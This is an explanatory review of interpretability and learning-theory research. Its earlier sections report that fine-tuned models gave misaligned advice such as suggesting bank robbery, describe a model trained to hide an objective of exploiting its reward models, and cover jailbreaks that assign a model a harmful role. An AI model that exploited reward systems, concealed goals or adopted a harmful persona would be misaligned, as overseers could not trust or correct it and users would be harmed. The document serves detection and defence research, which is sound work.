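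### Narrow training with broad effects

Some harmful tendencies are broad. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples.) The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The size of the effect also depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48.

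In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on incorrect car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected 1,000 features that had become more active after the harmful training, then added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see which caused misbehaviour. One of the most effective features responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in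 this one feature also separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many characters, including villains, from its original training text. A villain is more likely to give bad advice, so making the model more villainous lowers its loss on the bad examples but also changes its other answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found related features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

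The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared only once the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that reliably brought it out, and could compare the model before and after brief training. Someone looking for an unknown problem may have none of these advantages.

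### Finding a direction without a circuit

Representation engineering, the alternative to circuits that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, can find directions like this one without an autoencoder. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a good example. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure:

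1. Researchers write one instruction that asks for a trait, such as evil, and another that asks for its opposite. They collect the model's answers to the same questions under both.
2. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that make sense and show the intended trait.
3. They average the activations at one layer for each group of answers and subtract one average from the other. The result is the persona vector.
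4. They add a multiple of the vector to the model's activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait. This is called steering.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activations of (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The persona vector is the difference, (2, −1). Along this vector, the average evil answer scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the average harmless one scores 0. A new answer with activations (2.8, 1) scores 4.6, so it looks evil. Adding half the vector to the harmless average gives (2, 1.5), which is halfway to the evil average.

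A linear probe uses much the same calculation but learns the direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total s, and converts s to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −2.5, the new answer has a total of 2.1, which gives an 89% probability that the answer is evil.

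A probe takes little compute, but it shows only that the activations contain some information. Steering is a better test of whether the model uses that information. Both methods require someone to describe the trait or label examples of it first.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B, an open model, after 0.22% of its initial training. These early vectors still steered the finished model, which supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on characters the model has already learned. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue similarly in *Where is the Mind?* that training on a narrow coding task could hardly teach a model whom a villain would invite to dinner, so the model must already have had what it needed to answer. They describe persona vectors as "gateway features" that give access to many existing behaviours at once.

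### How much does one direction explain?

Anna Soligo and colleagues subtracted average activations in the same way to study emergent misalignment. As Nadaf recounts, removing the resulting direction from every layer of one misaligned model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models fine-tuned on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment. This is an example of emergent simplicity, since one direction accounts for most of a tendency that affects answers on many subjects. However, the models were all fine-tuned from the same original model, so they already had a lot in common.

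Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before the harmful training. He gave an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and extracted a small set of directions from the differences. When he removed these directions throughout the harmful fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the intervention and 27.5% when he removed random directions instead. Adding the extracted directions to the original model raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

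The same intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its fine-tuning examples. Nadaf didn't test whether the model could still portray a bad character on request, so he may have removed that more general ability. When he instead removed the directions after fine-tuning, the misalignment fell by only 36%. The directions seem to matter a great deal for how the tendency forms, but something else may help sustain it.

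A direction can also help researchers find the parts. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then copied the output of each attention head (one of the separate units that make up an attention layer) from a misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations in the misaligned direction.

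Three of the five most influential heads were the same in all three models. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. The test used only nine prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the work proceeded in a similar order to the research on bacterial growth, where a simple regularity helped biologists decide which molecules to investigate.

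*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same rate of misalignment may misbehave in entirely different ways. Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Harmful training also affects a model's answers to some questions more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would be affected from the model's activations before that training.

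### An axis from consultant to ghost

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a single variable that describes how far a model has strayed from its usual character. They asked three open models to play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for each role. The direction along which these averages varied most was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Roles such as consultant and evaluator were at one end, near the models' normal behaviour as assistants, and roles such as ghost and bard were at the other.

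This Assistant Axis is a controllable macroscopic variable. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value along the axis and raised any activation that fell below it. For example, if the minimum is 3 and an activation's value is 1, they add 2 units in the direction of the axis. In two of the models, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% when users assigned the model a harmful role to get such replies. The models did about as well as before on four tests of ability.

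The axis predicted harm less well. Its value after one exchange correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies in the next, so it accounted for only 15–27% of the variation. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. The axis also isn't closed, because its next value depends mostly on the user's latest message rather than on its previous value, so predicting it requires knowing what the user will say.

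### When a simple probe beats an autoencoder

In Google DeepMind's 2025 test for harmful intent, a simple baseline, a linear probe trained on a model's activations, outperformed probes trained on a sparse autoencoder's features. The baseline was nearly perfect, even on kinds of messages absent from its training data. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on new kinds of messages.

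A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than the ordinary one, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost some relevant information. This is a practical example of the problem with a 99% explanation, because a reconstruction can be accurate overall and still omit what a particular task requires.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, say that autoencoders helped them make progress faster than simpler forms of representation engineering. These results don't really conflict, because the DeepMind team knew what it wanted to detect and had labelled examples, whereas Wang and colleagues knew how their models misbehaved but not which internal change was responsible. The autoencoder gave them a list of candidates. Even when they compared activations only on the fine-tuning examples, without the questions that revealed the misbehaviour, the toxic persona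 feature was among the 100 features whose activation had risen most.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a problem in a model without being told what it was. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the systems that rate models' answers during training, even by exploiting flaws in those systems. One supposed flaw was that the systems gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

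Wang and colleagues note that some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data. The exercise is encouraging for decomposition, but the successful teams could also search the training data for clues. To measure how much the internal methods contributed, the organisers would have needed a team with the weights but no training data. Somebody had also deliberately trained the objective into the model, so it was probably easier to find than an accidental failure on one input in a million.

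Failing to find a harmful trait is weak evidence that it is absent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors to audit open models and reports that the standard procedure cannot extract some traits. The procedure needs answers that show the trait, and a model may refuse to give them. In at least one such case, a vector from a related fine-tuned model recovered the direction that the standard procedure had missed.

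So far, the coarse methods have been most useful for questions that someone could specify in advance, such as whether a message has harmful intent or whether a model is drifting away from its usual character. Decomposition has helped more with finding what changed inside a model and which components were responsible. Scaling laws describe average performance and haven't revealed hidden objectives.

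### Estimating failures too rare to test for

Sometimes people know which output they are worried about but not how often it will occur. Testing a model on a million random inputs has a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, studies a simple version of this problem, estimating how likely a small language model is to output a particular token next when its inputs come from a given source.

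One solution is to search for inputs that produce the token and then correct for how unusual they are. If the search picks an input 1,000 times as often as it would naturally occur, that input counts a thousandth as much. But if the search finds no input that produces the token, the estimate is zero.

Another solution is to split each recorded activation into a component that favours the token and a remainder, then combine components and remainders from different inputs. A thousand recordings give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even though none of the original inputs did. This works well only if the component and the remainder are independent. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare outputs.

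Parulekar and Liu propose to reach the rare event in stages. Their method samples plausible activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, generates new ones near them, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations pass each stage and it takes six stages to reach the token, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This can take far fewer samples than waiting for the event to happen by chance.

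This method doesn't require a circuit, but it requires a formula for determining which activations are plausible. That formula is derived from ordinary inputs, so it can be accurate for typical cases and wrong for extreme ones, as the Gaussian was for sums of waiting times.

Parulekar and Liu tested their method on networks with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method did better than recombining activations on the one- and four-layer networks and about as well on the two-layer network. When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, recombining activations could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side.

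These methods are still far from estimating how often a large model will do something dangerous. A harmful answer is usually many tokens long, and whether it is harmful can depend on the rest of the conversation. The estimate also depends on which inputs the model receives, and these change when someone deliberately tries to make it fail.

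## What would it take for each strategy to succeed on a trained network?

An estimate of how often a model will fail and an explanation of one of its answers both depend on assumptions about what happens inside the model. Researchers therefore need tests that a wrong account would fail. The tests for decomposition are more developed, partly because researchers can change any part of a network and observe the effect.

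### Swapping values between two inputs

Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z, and a researcher suspects that it adds x and y first. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use this example to explain a test based on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's internal state, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part. The test works as follows:

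1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as an algorithm, which computes S = x + y and then S + z.
2. She chooses a place in the network that might hold S, such as a group of neurons in one layer.
3. She runs the algorithm and the network on (4, 5, 6). She records the value of S, which is 9, and the activations at the chosen place.
4. She runs both on (1, 2, 3), but replaces S and the activations with the recorded ones. The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the network also gives 12, it passes for this pair of inputs.

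This swap, called an interchange intervention, has to work for many pairs. The pair above is a poor test on its own because the network would also output 12 if the chosen place held y + z or x + z. Using the recorded values from (4, 6, 9) instead would distinguish these possibilities.

| What the chosen place holds | Output for (1, 2, 3) with values from (4, 5, 6) | Output for (1, 2, 3) with values from (4, 6, 9) |
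|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Three digits make 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer can test them all. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% and an approximate one below that. A low score is only weak evidence for the hypothesis that the chosen place holds x + y, because the hypothesis would still be right for 6.7% of pairs if the place held y + z.

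Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the test to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A network based on BERT got about 88% of new examples right, and a simpler network got 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed a logical procedure that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase, but gave no sign that the simpler network did.

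### When the map does the work

A variable in the algorithm doesn't have to correspond to a single neuron. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network in which one neuron computes max(0, a − b) and another computes max(0, b − a). Neither neuron alone is enough to determine whether a equals b, but the two have the same value only when a equals b, so the pair corresponds to the single variable "a equals b".

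A variable can also correspond to a direction in activation space. The method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) trains a map that re-expresses a layer's activations so that swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. With this map, the test applies more widely but is also easier to pass.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons that hold x, y and z, and the next layer adds them up. A linear map can re-express the three values as x + y, x − y and z. If the input is (1, 2, 3) and we replace its x + y with the one from (4, 5, 6), we get 9, −1 and 3, which converts back to neuron values of 4, 5 and 3. The network outputs 12, as predicted. The hypothesis passes for every pair of inputs, although this layer has not added anything yet.

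A researcher can catch this mistake by also testing whether the layer holds x separately from y. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses such alternatives to study how GPT-2 small adds three numbers. It considers five possible states: all three numbers are still separate, one of the three pairs has been added, or all three have been added.

More flexible maps cause a more serious problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can then work out the input from the activations,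 calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. Because the map itself computes the algorithm's answer, we learn nothing about the network from the test.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights on 100% of swaps, although these models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

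Researchers could therefore allow only linear maps. But this assumes that networks represent information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that they sometimes don't. If researchers also allow nonlinear maps, nobody has a principled way to decide how flexible those maps may be.

Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago, when they asked what it takes for a physical system to run a program. If any mapping between physical states and the states of a program counts, even a rock could be running a word processor. Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a system must have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the program. Causal abstraction makes this reply more precise, but Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that it leaves open which mappings to allow. They argue that this question is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. An experiment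 by Sutter and colleagues supports this, since a flexible mapping failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training sentences.

Generalisation seems the right standard, provided the new inputs are different enough. The maps for the random models also worked on new sentences, as long as the names were familiar. Researchers should therefore test a map on new kinds of input and repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network to see how much of the score comes from the map.

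### How much can a short explanation recover?

An explanation could pass all these tests and still be as long as the list of weights, so it can also be judged by how much of the model's performance it recovers for its length. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters has a loss of 2, and a 300-kilobyte manual, about the length of a short novel, would let someone predict text with a loss of 2.5. At two bytes per parameter, the weights are 200 gigabytes, so the manual is over 600,000 times shorter.

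With a loss of 2.5, the manual recovers 94% of the large model's improvement over guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8. But according to the re-fitted scaling formula, a model with only 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would also reach about 2.5. The manual could therefore omit everything the large model can do that a model a hundredth of its size can't. It would still be a remarkable achievement, since even the small model's weights take up about 7,000 times as much space as the manual.

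The length of an explanation also depends on its reader. Someone who knows French can follow the instruction "use the subjunctive", but anyone else would need a grammar book too. A fair comparison between two explanations has to assume the same reader.

Measuring an explanation's length also helps with overly flexible maps. If the map counts as part of the explanation, a one-line algorithm that needs a map with millions of parameters is a long explanation. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers still have to decide how much extra length a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it.

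### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this idea exactly measurable in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used explanations of small networks to prove minimum levels of accuracy for those networks. They then compared the proofs by how much computation each one needed and how much accuracy it guaranteed.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 20 and 21 and the others are much smaller, 21 gets about 77% of the attention.

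The simplest proof runs a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that information can take only three routes through the network, and checking these routes takes less computation. The shortest useful proofs also rely on the explanation of how attention to a number increases with its size.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 networks |
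|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the three routes | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks' actual accuracy is 99.9%. The guarantee falls because a proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. At a given proof length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, so it can be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this grading method works for any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it, and rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

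The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors, each of size 0.01. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total is usually about 0.1 in size, but in the worst case it is 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest aiming for guarantees about typical cases instead.

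A compromise between the two strategies would still describe the network's parts but treat the leftover errors statistically, as physicists treat molecules. Its guarantee would cover typical cases, so it would be weakest for rare failures, in which many errors may happen to point the same way.

Gross and colleagues used inputs of four numbers because that was the longest length for which they could feasibly check every possibility. Nobody can run a language model on every possible input, so compact proofs would be even more valuable for language models. But a language model has many more layers in which errors can build up, and nobody has precisely defined a correct answer to most of the questions people ask it.

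### What a macroscopic law would have to do

For emergent simplicity to succeed, the macroscopic variables must be closed, meaning that adding small-scale detail to them doesn't improve predictions. Ideally, this would also hold for predictions about interventions. Rosas and colleagues compare closed variables to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on the details of the transistors that store them. If a few variables described a network's training this well, two networks with the same values of those variables would respond the same way to a change in the learning rate, whatever their individual weights.

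Causal abstraction has a very similar requirement, since changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect however the network represents it. Researchers can therefore use some of the same experiments for both strategies, even though they are looking for a different kind of variable in each.

A law should also predict something about a new network before anyone trains it. One such rule concerns batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. According to Simon and colleagues, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often barely changes the course of training. Theorists explained this by treating the choice of examples as random noise in a continuous process. They later argued that for adaptive methods, which adjust the step size for each parameter, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.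 An engineer who goes from 256 to 1,024 examples per step should therefore multiply the learning rate by four with a non-adaptive method and by two with an adaptive one, and a single training run could show that this advice is wrong.

Even a law that makes good predictions may not answer the question someone is asking. In neural collapse, an image classifier that has been trained for long enough usually represents all the images of a class in nearly the same way in its last hidden layer, and the averages for the different classes are equally far apart. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle around their common centre, and with ten, any two are about 96 degrees apart as seen from the centre. Researchers can predict this arrangement without looking at the weights. But the prediction is the same for every pair of classes, so a hospital can't use it to find out which two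 diseases its classifier is most likely to confuse.

### Are real networks approximations to infinite ones?

Much of learning mechanics relies on what Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis, the idea that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. Weather models similarly approximate continuous air with a finite number of boxes. Smaller boxes give a more accurate forecast but take more computation.

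A network's layers can play the role of the boxes. Suppose each of a network's L layers increases the activation by 1/L of its current value. An activation that starts at 1 ends at (1 + 1/L)^L, which is 2.59 with ten layers, 2.70 with 100, and 2.72 in the limit of infinitely many. A theorist who has solved the infinite network therefore knows roughly what the 100-layer network does.

It isn't always clear which infinite network to study. If each layer's contribution is scaled by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, and the contributions vary randomly, the activations follow a random path through the layers instead of changing smoothly. Theorists don't yet know which of these limits matters more for real networks. The choice of limit also depends on how the amount of data is treated. A network with unlimited parameters and a fixed dataset can fit every training example perfectly, so this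 limit doesn't reproduce the scaling laws for model size. Theorists may need to let the parameters and the data grow together.

Simon and colleagues say that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise, let alone proved it. The hypothesis implies that being finite saves computation, memory or data but generally makes a network worse. To refute it, someone would have to show that being finite has a general benefit that nothing else can provide. For example, narrow networks might consistently do better on new data than wide ones, even after researchers tuned the wide networks' learning rate, training time and penalties on large weights.

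This refutation would be hard to complete, because a defender could always suggest another adjustment to the wide network. But if many reasonable adjustments failed, the hypothesis would be much less plausible. Settings tuned on small networks have worked for training large ones, which is some evidence for the hypothesis, at least for width, since the best settings stop changing as networks get wider.

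If the hypothesis is true, a single neuron may be a sample from a large population, much like one molecule in a gas. Reductionists should then look for kinds of neuron that recur as networks grow, rather than for exactly the same neuron in each network.

### Is a fundamental theory possible?

Some people doubt that there will ever be a fundamental theory of deep learning, because researchers have looked for one for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that the systems worth explaining are fairly new, and that other major sciences also took decades to develop. Researchers discovered some of the regularities only after models became large. They can now test ideas quickly and cheaply, and many more people are working on the problem, including physicists and neuroscientists. These are good reasons to keep looking, but they don't show that a theory exists.

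A second objection is that the networks theorists can solve are far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that explaining language models will be hard, but point out that a theory of one component can be useful without a theory of the whole. Besides the rules for choosing learning rates, they mention methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples and new training algorithms inspired by theory. These examples are convincing evidence that theory can help engineers, but weaker evidence that the separate theories will eventually combine into a theory of the whole model.

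Perhaps the important theory would be about data instead of networks. The no-free-lunch theorem supports part of this objection. If every possible labelling of a set of images were equally likely, the labels a network had seen would carry no information about the rest, so no learning method could do better than guessing. Neural networks must therefore succeed because real data have structure. Simon and colleagues accept this and say researchers need both a theory of that structure and a theory of how networks learn it.

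Other critics say that what matters is a model's behaviour, and that a theory of training is too far removed from behaviour to explain it. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers can study networks at the levels of physics, biology and psychology, where psychology includes a model's personality and goals. They place learning mechanics at the level of physics and mechanistic interpretability at the level of biology, and expect researchers to need all three levels. They concede a lot with this reply, since it means that learning mechanics alone won't reveal whether a model has a harmful goal.

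Finally, AI systems might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts working with AI are more likely to make the important advances. They add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. This point seems stronger than their prediction, which depends on how quickly AI systems improve at mathematics and research.

### Testing what interpretability assumes

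Simon and colleagues want the two strategies to support each other. Nobody can write down a short formula that tells cats from dogs using the brightness of each pixel, so a mathematical theory needs help from interpretability to deal with meaning. In return, theorists could work out when interpretability's main assumptions hold:

- Linearity: features correspond to directions in activation space.
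- Locality: researchers can find a feature or circuit in a particular subset of the network's components.
- Sparsity: each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Compositionality: complicated computations are combinations of simpler ones.

Researchers mostly check these assumptions case by case, and the results are mixed. The modular addition network places numbers on circles, so it needs two directions per circle instead of one per number. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons to make Llama get one fact wrong, which suggests that locality holds only loosely for facts. A theory could explain such exceptions by deriving the assumptions from the data and the training process. The theory of lazy and rich training already does a little of this by predicting when hidden neurons will change enough to learn features.

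Theorists have also derived a circuit that interpretability researchers had already found, the induction head. This is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Hora" came before "builds" earlier in a text, the head helps the model predict "builds" the next time "Hora" appears. As Gross and colleagues recount, Eshaan Nichani and colleagues proved that training produces induction heads in a much simplified transformer with two layers. Results like this would join the two strategies, because they explain why a part exists as well as what it does. But the proof covers only one task and one such network, and Simon and colleagues still list a formal definition of "feature" among the field's open problems.

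### Singular learning theory

Another proposal starts from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In the network with two neurons, for example, only the product w₁w₂ affects the output when the inputs and weights are positive, so the network behaves as if it had one parameter.

The theory describes how strongly data favour one region of parameter space over another, from the point of view of someone who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. With n examples, the favoured region is roughly the one with the lowest value of

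nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ measures how complex the solution is. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. In the two-neuron network it is 1/2 instead of 1.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 5, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 10. With 3,000 examples, the formula favours the simple solution by about 20,000 to one, but with 5,000 it favours the complex one by more than 1,600 to one. A gradual increase in data therefore causes a fairly sudden change in which solution is best.

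Jesse Hoogland and colleagues proposed using this theory to study how networks develop, hoping that such changes mark when new circuits form. If they do, researchers could use a macroscopic measurement to decide when to look for a new circuit. However, the formula describes how a Bayesian would weigh solutions, while ordinary training moves one network through parameter space step by step and may never reach the favoured solution. Simon and colleagues think this research shares their goal and could exchange tools with theirs, but they don't credit it with any law for large networks as well tested as the scaling laws or the edge of stability.

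### Renormalizing features

Renormalization could combine the two strategies more directly. Researchers would start with a network's features, merge them into groups, and check which details still affect the network's behavior. If most details stopped mattering, a few large-scale features would be enough to describe that behavior, and researchers would know how each one was made from smaller parts.

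Suppose a network has one feature for poodles, with activation p, and one for terriers, with activation t. If a later neuron for barking computes 0.9p + 0.9t, the sum p + t is enough to predict its output, and a researcher can merge the two features into one for dogs. If another neuron, for curly fur, depends on p alone, merging the features loses information that the network uses. The right grouping therefore depends on which of the network's outputs someone wants to explain.

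Researchers also don't know which features to merge first. Physicists can group neighboring atoms in a magnet, but features have no obvious positions. Researchers could group features that have similar directions, tend to be active together, or have similar effects, and each choice might lead to a different large-scale description. So far, Simon and colleagues use renormalization only as an analogy for why networks that differ in detail might behave alike. To turn the analogy into a result, researchers would need a merging procedure that works for several networks, and evidence that the merged features predict the effects of interventions about as well as the original ones.
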